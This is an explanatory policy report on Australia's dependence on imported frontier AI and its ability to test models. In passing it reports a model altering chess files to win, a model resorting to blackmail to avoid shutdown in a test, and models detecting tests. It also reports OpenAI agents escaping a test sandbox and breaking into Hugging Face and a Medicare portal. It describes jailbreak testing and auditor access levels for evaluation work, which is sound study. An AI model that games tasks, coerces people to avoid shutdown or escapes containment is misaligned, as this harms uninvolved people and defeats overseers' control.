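# Australia's dependence on imported frontier AI and its capacity to evaluate it

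## What it means to import frontier AI and to test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier models write text and computer code, answer technical questions and, with suitable software, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Australia builds none, so it imports frontier AI. Its households, companies and government agencies pay to use models that a few companies, nearly all of them American, make and control. The Australian AI Safety Institute (from here on the Australian institute), a small body within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, tests some of these models and advises the regulators and agencies that have to deal with them.

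The term "frontier" has no fixed definition. When the federal government announced in November 2026 that it would regulate frontier companies, it described their products as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the announcement, notes that the government gave no threshold for which models count. Any threshold will be hard to define because a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next.

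Most leading AI models come from the United States and China. The two countries released 73 between them in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13, according to Hannah Merchant (2026) in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre. The most advanced models were all American, with the Chinese ones some months behind. Cost explains much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* cites a forecast that training alone will cost more than a billion by 2027.

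That money buys a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the model. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve. Whoever holds the final weights can run, change and inspect the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through a service the developer can change or withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it. Nobody can recall a published model, so a foreign developer cannot take it away from an Australian user, or from a criminal who has removed its safeguards.

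### How a request reaches a model

Suppose a hospital in Sydney uses software that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter, and the software is built on Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. When the doctor requests a letter, the software sends the notes over the internet to a cloud company that runs the model, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Chips in an AWS data centre process the notes using Claude's weights, produce the letter and send it back. Running a finished model on a new input is called inference.

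The choice of data centre depends on a setting, and the doctor would have no reason to notice the difference. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5* (2025) describes an Australian arrangement that sends a request from Sydney to machines in Sydney or Melbourne. The global option in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) can send a request to any supported commercial region in the world.

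A public servant's request takes a slightly longer route, through GovAI, a platform that the Department of Finance operates. The request passes from a chat window to a brokerage layer, which directs it to one of several companies' models. According to techpartner.news' *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion*, these models run on Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and AWS installations in Australian data centres. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that every model behind the chat service must run onshore. According to GovAI, model providers do not keep users' prompts for training.

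These rules give the government real control over its data, which is easily confused with control over the model. The AWS notice *Amazon SageMaker Data Agent now supports geo-specific inference for Japan and Australia* (2026) fairly describes onshore processing as a way to meet "data sovereignty requirements". But the developer of a closed model still decides who may use it, for what purposes, at what price and in which version. GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* warns agencies that the newest versions may reach its Australian-hosted service late.

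American companies own most of the large cloud facilities in Australia. Merchant argues that this gives the US government "jurisdictional hooks", because it could direct an American provider to restrict computing that is already on Australian soil. She allows that contracts and Australian law would give the Australian government some means of resisting, but no guarantee of success. Housing the hardware in an Australian-owned data centre does little to change this. For example, NEXTDC, a local data-centre company, has a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI in which Microsoft's infrastructure serves the models from NEXTDC's building.

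Most of the money Australians spend on AI also leaves the country. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, estimates that they spend perhaps A$5–8 billion a year. In *Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI*, he estimates that about 5 cents of each dollar a customer pays to a frontier company goes to electricity, 10 cents to the physical data centre, and 35 to 45 cents to chips and other computing equipment. The rest pays for engineers, software, new models and any return to investors. Charlton calls these figures indicative, and no official series supports them, but even a large correction would leave the host country with the lower-value parts of the business.

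Holding the weights would reduce the developer's control. An agency can download an open-weight model, or a developer can agree to install a closed one inside a classified facility, and either model will keep working if relations deteriorate. But it will become outdated. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", because each new version needs a new agreement, and open models depend on developers continuing to release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. How much this lag matters is debatable, but it matters less for writing discharge letters than for defending a network against someone with the newer model.

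### Four things an importer lacks

A country that imports its frontier AI cannot be sure that supply will continue. If a suburban clinic has replaced its typists with a model that writes its letters, and the developer withdraws the model or the US government orders it to, the clinic will have a backlog by lunchtime and nobody in Canberra can turn the model back on. A similar cut-off happened in June 2026, when a US directive against foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two of its strongest models for everyone. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* argues that with a home-grown model, even a weaker one, such a cut-off would be a nuisance rather than crippling. Merchant thinks a lagging model could not stand in for a frontier one. A weaker model would probably be good enough for the clinic, but not for a security agency looking for software flaws.

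An importing country also doesn't know what the model can do. For example, a pharmacist may have found a chatbot reliable on drug interactions for months when the developer replaces the underlying model. The chatbot looks the same, and neither the pharmacist nor the health department can tell whether its answers have become better or worse. Results from elsewhere are a poor guide, because current models can do very well on hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict performance in real use.

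A country that imports a model also has little influence over how the developer builds it. If a tenant in Brisbane asks about an eviction notice and gets advice that would suit a tenant in Ohio, the state's tenancy authority can complain, but it had no part in choosing the training data or the rules the model follows, and it cannot retrain the model. An imported model may also reflect foreign values. The Nightly's *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* reports a warning that heavy reliance on foreign models could tie Australia to foreign governments' agendas, with President Trump's campaign over "woke" AI as the example.

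The last gap is timely notice when something goes wrong. A driver expects a letter from the manufacturer if the airbags are faulty, but a medical practice whose AI booking assistant has been opening patient files may hear nothing for months, because the evidence is in the logs of a company overseas. The federal government has also experienced such a delay. KultureGeek's *L'Australie prépare un régulateur de l'IA après l'intrusion d'un agent d'OpenAI* reports that an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and that OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September.

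Testing directly provides only knowledge of a model. It may help a little with influence, since a government that can demonstrate a fault has concrete evidence to raise with the developer, and testers who know how a model usually behaves may recognise an incident sooner. But testing cannot secure access to a model, which a country could lose overnight even if it had an excellent testing laboratory.

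### What an evaluation measures, and who does what with the result

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers use different methods for each.

A capability test gives a model a task and measures whether it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best-known government testing body, has tested models on hacking tasks graded by how much experience a human would need to complete them. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

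Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when it has room to choose. Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to researchers in Sydney, described one in which researchers told models to beat a strong chess engine. A leading model that was losing altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces, though nobody had suggested it, and so forced the engine to resign. In another test, a model that managed a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had designed that scenario to put the model under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model in an ordinary office would do the same.

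To test safeguards, UK AISI's staff act as attackers. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers still found a way past the protections of every system they tried.

A good score on one kind of test does not always make up for a bad score on another. Strong safeguards can offset a worrying capability in a closed model, because every user has to go through the developer's service. They offset much less in an open-weight model, because users can retrain the safeguards away. Behaviour is the hardest to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model may behave well in a test only because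 it detects that it is being tested. How much a tester can discover also depends on how much access the developer grants.

Charlton compared this to aviation, where no aircraft flies without an airworthiness certificate. The comparison is useful partly because it shows what the Australian institute cannot do. In aviation, test engineers measure how the wing performs, a regulator decides whether the aircraft may carry passengers, auditors check that the airline did the required maintenance, and investigators work out what failed after a crash. The Australian institute does the test engineer's job and advises the regulators. Because it is not a regulator itself, it can find a fault in a model but cannot fine the developer. Under the government's proposals of November 2026, a separate new regulator would have that power. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet did the investigator's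 job when it led the review of the Medicare intrusion.

Evaluators and auditors are the easiest to confuse. An auditor checks whether an organisation or system complies with a standard. A developer could pass an audit by keeping every promise in its safety policy and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the policy never mentioned. An evaluator could find that ability but have no rule to cite against it. A parliamentary committee has recommended both evaluators and auditors for frontier companies. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that these evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access". People in that position would probably do some auditing as well.

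### Whether an importer should run its own tests

Developers test their models before release, and UK AISI tests many of them too. Why should Australia join in?

One answer is that developers assess their own models. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an international scientific review, reports that outsiders find such commitments difficult to verify. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information and move fast. In a University of Queensland survey, 23 per cent of Australians said they trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release by campaigners for the institute. The figure is evidence of distrust, but it does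 not show that the companies' tests are bad.

One weakness of relying on allies is that their priorities can change. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, published while Ed Husic was industry minister, argued that American deregulation made it less likely that anyone would deal with the risks inside the frontier companies, and that Australia therefore had to act. Allies may also have little reason to test for what Australia most needs to know, such as how a model handles the Australian medicines system. Someone in Canberra also has to be able to read foreign test reports critically, a skill people mostly learn by running tests.

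Sceptics argue that Australia may test models too late. Britain and the United States can test models from companies on their own soil before release, but the blog hey.paris objects that Australia may only get to evaluate systems after their worldwide release, "which is less prevention than documentation". Sceptics also point out that skilled testers are hard to hire, with ten governments now in the international network of testing institutes and commercial testing firms growing. If one of these testers spent three months in Canberra repeating a British hacking test, Australia would learn very little for the salary it paid.

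The timing objection is weaker than it looks, because a model that goes on sale in March may not reach a hospital until September, and a test in between can still change the hospital's decision. Developers also update closed models after release, so a later test may be the first of the version in use. The objection about scarce skill is much harder to answer, and the government has partly conceded it by sharing the work. In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. Australian researchers had already contributed to a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on whether models follow their safety rules in different languages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes that exercise.

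Even if Australia avoids duplication, it must still choose what to test. Merchant would limit the Australian institute to national security evaluations, arguing that Washington trusts few countries enough for classified work. hey.paris lists risks specific to Australian deployment as another possible focus, which would require the same few specialists to assess AI in hospitals and welfare offices. The government has so far chosen a broad role for Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose *About us* page lists its tasks as testing new models, supporting regulators across government and shaping international rules.

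## 2023 to 2025: reliance on foreign models and the plan for an institute

The Australian government first set out to regulate how people use AI. It opened a public consultation in 2023. Its interim response of January 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, reported broad agreement that voluntary promises from companies would not prevent harm. The government was considering compulsory rules, which it called guardrails, but only for high-risk settings. They would not apply to software that plans parcel deliveries or manages traffic. The government had not decided whether to change existing regulations or write a new AI law (iTnews, *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*), and it took almost two years to do so.

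Australia's commitments on testing came from diplomacy. In May 2024, Australia, nine other countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) expresses support for "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". This wording did not require any country to found an institute, since a research programme could satisfy it.

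A larger group of ministers signed a second statement the next day, but only part of it applied to Australia. The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which required nothing of Australia because nobody develops frontier models there. They also accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models used in their countries, which did apply to Australia as an importer. An annex to the leaders' declaration was more useful to Australia because the signatories stated an intention to share information about models' capabilities and to build tests together, although a country needs people who can run tests before it has much to contribute.

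### From guardrails to the Senate report

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten guardrails for companies that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. These companies would have to test their systems during development and in use, be open about how they built and used them, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The department outlined three ways Parliament could put the guardrails into law: amend the existing rules field by field, pass a framework law that amended existing laws, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

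The scheme had two categories of high-risk AI, as Chambers and Partners' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* explains. The first covered systems with known or foreseeable uses, such as software that ranks patients in an emergency department, where a regulator can work out who might be harmed. The second covered general-purpose models, which include every frontier model. These are harder to judge by their use, because the same model might draft a speech or help someone write malware. Australia imports these models, so this part of the scheme came closest to addressing the country's dependence.

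The department described general-purpose models as AI systems "that could be used for a wide range of purposes", which could cover a great deal of software. The Reserve Bank of Australia asked for clarification in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The consultation lasted a month, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions within two weeks of the closing date.

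Meanwhile, a Senate committee held its own inquiry into the adoption of AI and tabled a 222-page report on 27 November 2024. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) reprints its recommendations. The committee wanted the single AI Act to be adopted and to define high-risk uses by principle, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models such as large language models. It also recommended more support for "sovereign AI capability", roughly the ability to build and control AI at home, in fields where Australia already had an advantage. Most of the other recommendations concerned workers, copyright and automated government decisions.

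None of the committee's 13 recommendations was for a public body to test models. The committee proposed legal duties for developers of the most advanced models but did not identify who in Australia would have the technical skill to check compliance.

### The argument over an AI law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued for new guardrails mainly because they would apply before anyone came to harm. Privacy, consumer and discrimination law all apply to AI, but Australia had few rules for how companies develop it, although it had such rules for gene technology and nuclear technology. The department also argued that regulation would help business, because low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI. This argument was weaker, since more than a third of small and medium businesses had adopted AI by 2025 without such a law, which suggests that adoption did not depend on one.

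Two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, made the opposing case in *Dissenting report*. They accepted that Parliament might eventually need an AI Act, but only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They cited industry bodies that pointed to the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law, and warned that another layer of rules would hurt productivity, which was already barely growing. They also thought a robust principle for identifying high-risk AI would make a list, including its entry for general-purpose models, unnecessary.

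The senators' economic evidence was thin. They cited forecasts that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy, but in the department's paper that figure is the top of a range starting at A$45 billion, and the estimate came from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group. They also called the government's inaction "a disgrace" and quoted the department's admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI.

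Existing law works well when AI causes a familiar kind of harm. If a bank's software refuses people loans because of their race, that is discrimination, and the law already provides a remedy. The law works much less well for a model that has just become good at finding flaws in hospital software, because no patient has been harmed yet and it is unclear which regulator should act or what it would allege. The case for new law is therefore much stronger for general-purpose models than for the everyday uses that took up most of the debate. This also counts against the senators' view of the list, since a definition based on use could easily miss a model that has no particular use.

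Either side would still have needed someone who could find out what a model could do. A regulator enforcing an AI Act has to know whether a developer's test results are believable, and so does one enforcing the Privacy Act.

### The National AI Plan and the reply to the Senate

In December 2025 the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), which makes Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Fifteen months earlier the same department had reported that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. In the plan it argued that the existing approach was flexible and used regulators' existing expertise. Those are sensible reasons to leave medical software with the medicines regulator, but they do little to answer the department's earlier point that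 few Australian rules apply to the companies that develop the models.

Under the plan, the Australian institute would address that gap. It would study what the department called upstream risks, which arise from a model's abilities and from how its developer built and trained it. It would also help other agencies respond to downstream harms, the effects on people once someone uses the system. For example, if a new model invented drug dosages more often than its predecessor, the institute could discover this through testing and warn the health authorities, who would decide what to do under their own laws. The plan did not specify what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

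The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It grouped its answers by theme and did not say outright whether it accepted the recommendation for an AI Act, but it repeated that established laws would remain the foundation, which amounts to a refusal. It did not directly answer whether general-purpose models were high-risk, and without a high-risk law there was no high-risk list to put them on. It confirmed A$29.8 million over four years for the Australian institute.

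The reply also shows, in a small way, how policy can fall behind the technology. On the threat to jobs, the government cited a study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations with high exposure to automation. The study forecast that the most significant effects on employment were at least a decade away. It assessed jobs against the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The 4 per cent figure may still be about right, but checking it would require testing newer models on the same work.

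### How dependent Australia was

Australians had taken up imported AI quickly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that, adjusted for population, Australia ranked third in the world for use of Claude. About 40 per cent of organisations in the cities and 29 per cent of those in the regions were adopting AI. These figures measure how widely people use AI, which is only part of dependence. A florist who asks a chatbot for slogans and a clinic that has replaced its typists with AI both count as adopters, but the florist would hardly notice if the chatbot disappeared.

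Investment was preparing Australia to host AI developed elsewhere more than to build its own. Data centres in the country attracted A$10 billion in 2024, second only to the United States. Private investors put A$700 million into Australian AI firms that year, about a fourteenth as much. An even split among the industry's more than 1,500 companies would have given each less than A$500,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to develop.

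Public money did little to change this reliance. The plan brought together more than A$460 million in existing AI funding, most of it research grants. The department presented GovAI as an investment in "sovereign AI", although foreign companies make the models it uses.

Computing power is the hardest part of the dependence to measure. One estimate, best treated as unverified, gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Owners do not disclose every machine, and each country's share depends on whether machines are counted by location or by ownership. An Amazon data centre in Sydney, for example, would count as Australian by location but American by ownership. In December 2025 the Australian government was still mapping the computing power available in the country and looking for gaps, so there was no settled national assessment to compare with the estimate.

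### Scoring 103 capabilities

The most thorough attempt to measure Australia's position is *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank. It divides AI into 103 capabilities, from mineral supplies to international influence, and scores the country on each. The think tank published a draft for comment in November 2025 and the final version in June 2026, and more than 250 experts contributed.

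Each capability gets a maturity rating, for how developed it is in Australia, and a sovereignty rating. The sovereignty rating covers how far Australia controls the capability and whether the country has reliable access through partners, could switch to an alternative, and has leverage over others. The researchers combine the two ratings with an estimate of how scarce the capability is worldwide to produce an "agency" score, intended to measure national competitive advantage.

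Australia scores well on critical minerals because it has deposits that other countries want. It has access to frontier models through commercial contracts and some choice among suppliers, but it does not control the models and has little bargaining power in that market. A simple test of whether Australia has "sovereign AI" would pass the minerals and fail the models. Under the scoring, a country can also depend on others for a capability and still have some say over the terms.

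*Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the country had very high agency in eight capabilities, high agency in 58 and low agency in only two. Five of the top eight were kinds of data, such as medical and geospatial records. The other three were critical minerals, computer vision and international influence. The researchers nevertheless rated Australia's overall AI maturity as only "emerging".

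The results that bear on frontier AI were less flattering:

| Area | What the assessment found |
|---|---|
| Models | Low competitive advantage in building frontier models, but very high agency in developing computer vision models |
| Computing power | Low competitive advantage in making AI chips; computing for the public sector and public-interest work was a gap to prioritise |
| Safety | The November 2025 draft rated model safety and alignment as "emerging"; the final report listed regulatory oversight as a gap |

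*From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025), a notice from the Australian Computer Society about the draft, is the source of the safety rating. The draft covered 101 capabilities. "Model safety and alignment" is broader than evaluation, since it also includes making models behave well. The Australian Government listed AI evaluation among the country's leading research strengths. Both assessments could be right, since a country can have a handful of excellent researchers in a field without having enough to test each important model as it comes out.

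The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put Australia's share of the world's AI research publications at 1.9 per cent, well above its share of population, and reported that demand for workers with AI skills had tripled since 2015. These figures give little indication of whether Australia had enough people who could test a frontier model, because they do not measure how many skilled workers could break a model's safeguards or would accept a public servant's salary to do so.

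Expert scoring of this kind is good for setting priorities because it makes people specify which part of AI they mean and can expose a mismatch between strengths and spending. The National AI Plan, for example, contained significant commitments to only two of the eight strongest capabilities. The researchers also argue that some of the plan's omissions are sensible, because Australia would gain little by trying to make its own advanced chips.

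The scores are informed opinions, and experts may be generous about their own fields. According to the ACS notice, the researchers asked the public whether they had rated any area too high or too low, which is a useful check but still relies on opinion. The total number of capabilities is also misleading as a measure of security. Frontier models and demographic data each count as one of the 103 capabilities, but excellent demographic data would not replace a model that an American company withdraws.

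Zoe Jay Hawkins, the lead author, responds that Australia can use its strengths to bargain. She suggested using critical minerals to secure a supply of AI chips, much as the prime minister had used gas reserves to secure diesel. That could work for chips, which need physical materials, but it is harder to see how it would work for access to a model, where the decision may lie with a software company that buys no minerals from Australia. The government would have to persuade Washington to include model access in the same bargain.

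### Who could already test models

Australia already had some AI expertise. CSIRO, the national science agency, has a data and digital research arm called Data61, and CSIRO's scientists were applying AI in the field. In Kakadu National Park, they worked with Traditional Owners and park managers on software that finds invasive para grass in drone photographs. Even that project used a Microsoft tool to analyse the images. Making the software useful in a wetland took skill, but checking whether a program can recognise para grass is a much narrower job than finding out what a general-purpose model might help a criminal do.

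The Gradient Institute's work was closer to evaluation. It is an independent research body that sells no AI products and has no shareholders. Its *Impact Report 2025* describes its purpose as helping decision-makers understand what AI systems can do. It later worked with the Australian institute on the risks of several AI agents acting together, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light*. Universities also had relevant knowledge. The ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, told the Senate inquiry how bias in training data carries over into a model's output. Small commercial firms could test a chatbot for the company that had bought it, but they usually had no more access to the underlying model than any other customer.

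The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, probably had the most relevant skills for judging whether a model could help someone attack a network. There is no public record of how extensively it had tested frontier models. The National AI Plan explicitly excluded the separate arrangements of the defence and intelligence agencies. Classified results would also be of little use to a hospital choosing software.

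These people could do good work when someone organised it. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, several countries tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security risks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, and Australia contributed (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in The Strategist, argued that Australia should build a sovereign evaluation capability. It pointed to criminals with only basic technical skills who had used Claude for large-scale extortion.

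None of these groups had a right of access to the models. No Australian law required developers to give outside testers access before release or to let them examine a model's weights, and the Seoul texts created no such duty for models built overseas. A researcher in Melbourne who suspected that a new model was dangerous could only buy a subscription or ask the developer for access. The Australian institute might get a quicker reply because it would be a government body, but the National AI Plan gave it no power to insist on one.

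## What testing a frontier model requires

A tester with a right of access would still have most of the work to do. Someone has to decide which danger to look for, build tasks to expose it, pay for the computing and check that the results mean what they appear to mean. UK AISI did all this for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network, and Australia could plausibly want to run something similar.

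### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

An evaluation begins with a question about harm. For The Last Ones, it was whether a model that already had a foothold in a company's network could take over the rest without human help. Choosing the question requires neither computing power nor access to a model, and Australia is better placed than anyone else to choose questions about its own hospitals and agencies. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a head of testing at the Australian institute, it listed weapons misuse, hacking, loss of control over AI, influence operations and wider risks to society. Each needs its own tasks, and most need their own specialists.

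UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a practice network of about 20 machines with planted weaknesses. A model has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI also has a set of shorter tasks in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI judged how hard these are by timing human experts on more than a third of them and using experts' estimates for the rest. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions, presumably because each attempt takes a full day of an expensive specialist's time.

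Australia could build tasks like these on its own. But the people with the right skills probably work for the Australian Signals Directorate or private cybersecurity firms, and they would have to stop defending real networks while they built the tasks.

A test requires classified knowledge when the task or its answer key contains a secret. A practice network with publicly known flaws doesn't require any, but a test of whether a model could break into an Australian defence network would, because a realistic copy would show an enemy how to attack the real one. For nuclear weapons, a tester who has read only public material may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right. Australia has no nuclear weapons programme, so it would probably need American or British specialists to mark the answers. Merchant's point that Washington trusts few countries with classified work suggests an advantage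 for Australia if it is one of them.

Biology tests can produce material that is dangerous but not classified. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus more harmful would be useful to a terrorist, so testers need vetting and secure storage even if no document is marked secret. They also need a laboratory and a group of novices to check some claims, such as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's report that models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Australian universities have the laboratories, but such a study would take months.

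### What each grade of access can show

The tester then needs access to the model. Developers decide how much access outside testers get, and often let them use only the model's ordinary service, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The conclusions testers can draw depend heavily on their level of access.

| What the developer grants | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
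|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests and read answers, with the usual filters and limits | What an ordinary user can get from the model |
| Version with safeguards off | Request harmful help without refusals or filters | How much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| Visible reasoning | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Whether a failure looks like inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
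| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | What a determined user could bring out of it |
| Weights | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Whether there are signs of abilities or behaviour that ordinary requests did not trigger |
| Embedded staff | Work inside the developer, ideally with its logs, training data and internal results | Whether the developer's own tests and safeguards work as it claims |

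If a tester runs The Last Ones on the public version of a model and the model refuses to attack, the tester learns that the safeguards stop a direct request, but not whether the model could have taken over the network. Running the same test with the safeguards off would measure that. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both a version without safeguards and visible reasoning as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the model's outputs. It classes fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, an intermediate level, and full inspection of the internals as white-box access.

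In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders had to see inside a model to audit it properly. Researchers have since begun to measure how much this access helps, and the benefit varies greatly with the question an audit is trying to answer.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small detection programs to do three auditing tasks, varying each program's size, number of queries and level of access to the audited model. One task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. Extra queries helped much more than extra access, because the unfairness was already visible in the model's outputs and the program only needed enough of them to measure it. Another task was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different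 input. Programs with access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at this, however many queries they had.

The remaining task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The researchers scored each program by how often it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The programs averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the internal layer closest to the output, and reached 0.98 with that access and all 3,000 transcripts. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

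These results suggest that a country with little bargaining power should request the access each question needs, and save its influence for the questions that need more. To find out whether a model gives worse answers to people in remote communities, the Australian institute might need only the publicly available service and a great many queries. But the study only weakly supports any exact rule. The audited models in the first two jobs were tiny, with five inputs each. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, so a tester with complete access to a developer's model would still lack a reliable lie detector.

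Deep access to a model can reveal things that queries are unlikely to uncover, however many are run. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

Evaluators also need enough time with the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is enough time to run existing tests but not to design new ones, so an Australian team would need to finish designing its tests before its access began.

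Evaluators embedded at the developer could in principle see the most, but the developer can still restrict their access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Embedded evaluators may also find it harder to stay independent of the company. A regulator that arrives after an incident usually has even less access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes such a regulator as the typical black-box investigator, whereas the organisation that deployed the model at least has its own logs, so if a model misbehaved in a Perth hospital, the hospital might hold better evidence than the government.

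### Why open-weight models are easier

With an open-weight model, an Australian team can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and inspect its internal activity without asking the developer or sending it any data. It can also repeat a test on exactly the same model two years later. Testing a large model takes several expensive chips, but Australia could buy or rent those, so the whole test can take place in the country. However, published weights do not usually come with the training data or the developer's internal test results.

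None of this is possible with a closed model unless the developer agrees, even when the model runs in a Sydney data centre. Australia could do the same tests only if the developer installed the model in a facility where Australian staff could inspect it, or gave them equivalent access to its own systems.

Open-weight models are worth testing in their own right. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But testing open-weight models is a poor substitute for testing the closed models that Australians use most. On UK AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight model in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.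 A team that tested only open-weight models could become very skilled and still have no direct evidence about the newest closed models used in Australia.

### Building the test environment and drawing out full ability

A model attacking a practice network must not be able to reach a real one. Testers therefore give the model a command line and other tools inside a sandbox, a set of machines cut off from everything the test does not need. The sandbox is never fully isolated when the model is closed, because the weights are on someone else's computers and every command has to travel from there. Security staff have to allow that connection and block the rest. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, so a mistake can hurt people unconnected to the test. An Australian team could build a sandbox on rented servers without classified knowledge, provided it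 had engineers who knew how to contain a capable model.

The next requirement is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing, so that a low score does not just reflect a weak test. Testers measure the computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished with a budget below 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million could have wrongly concluded that no model was capable of the attack.

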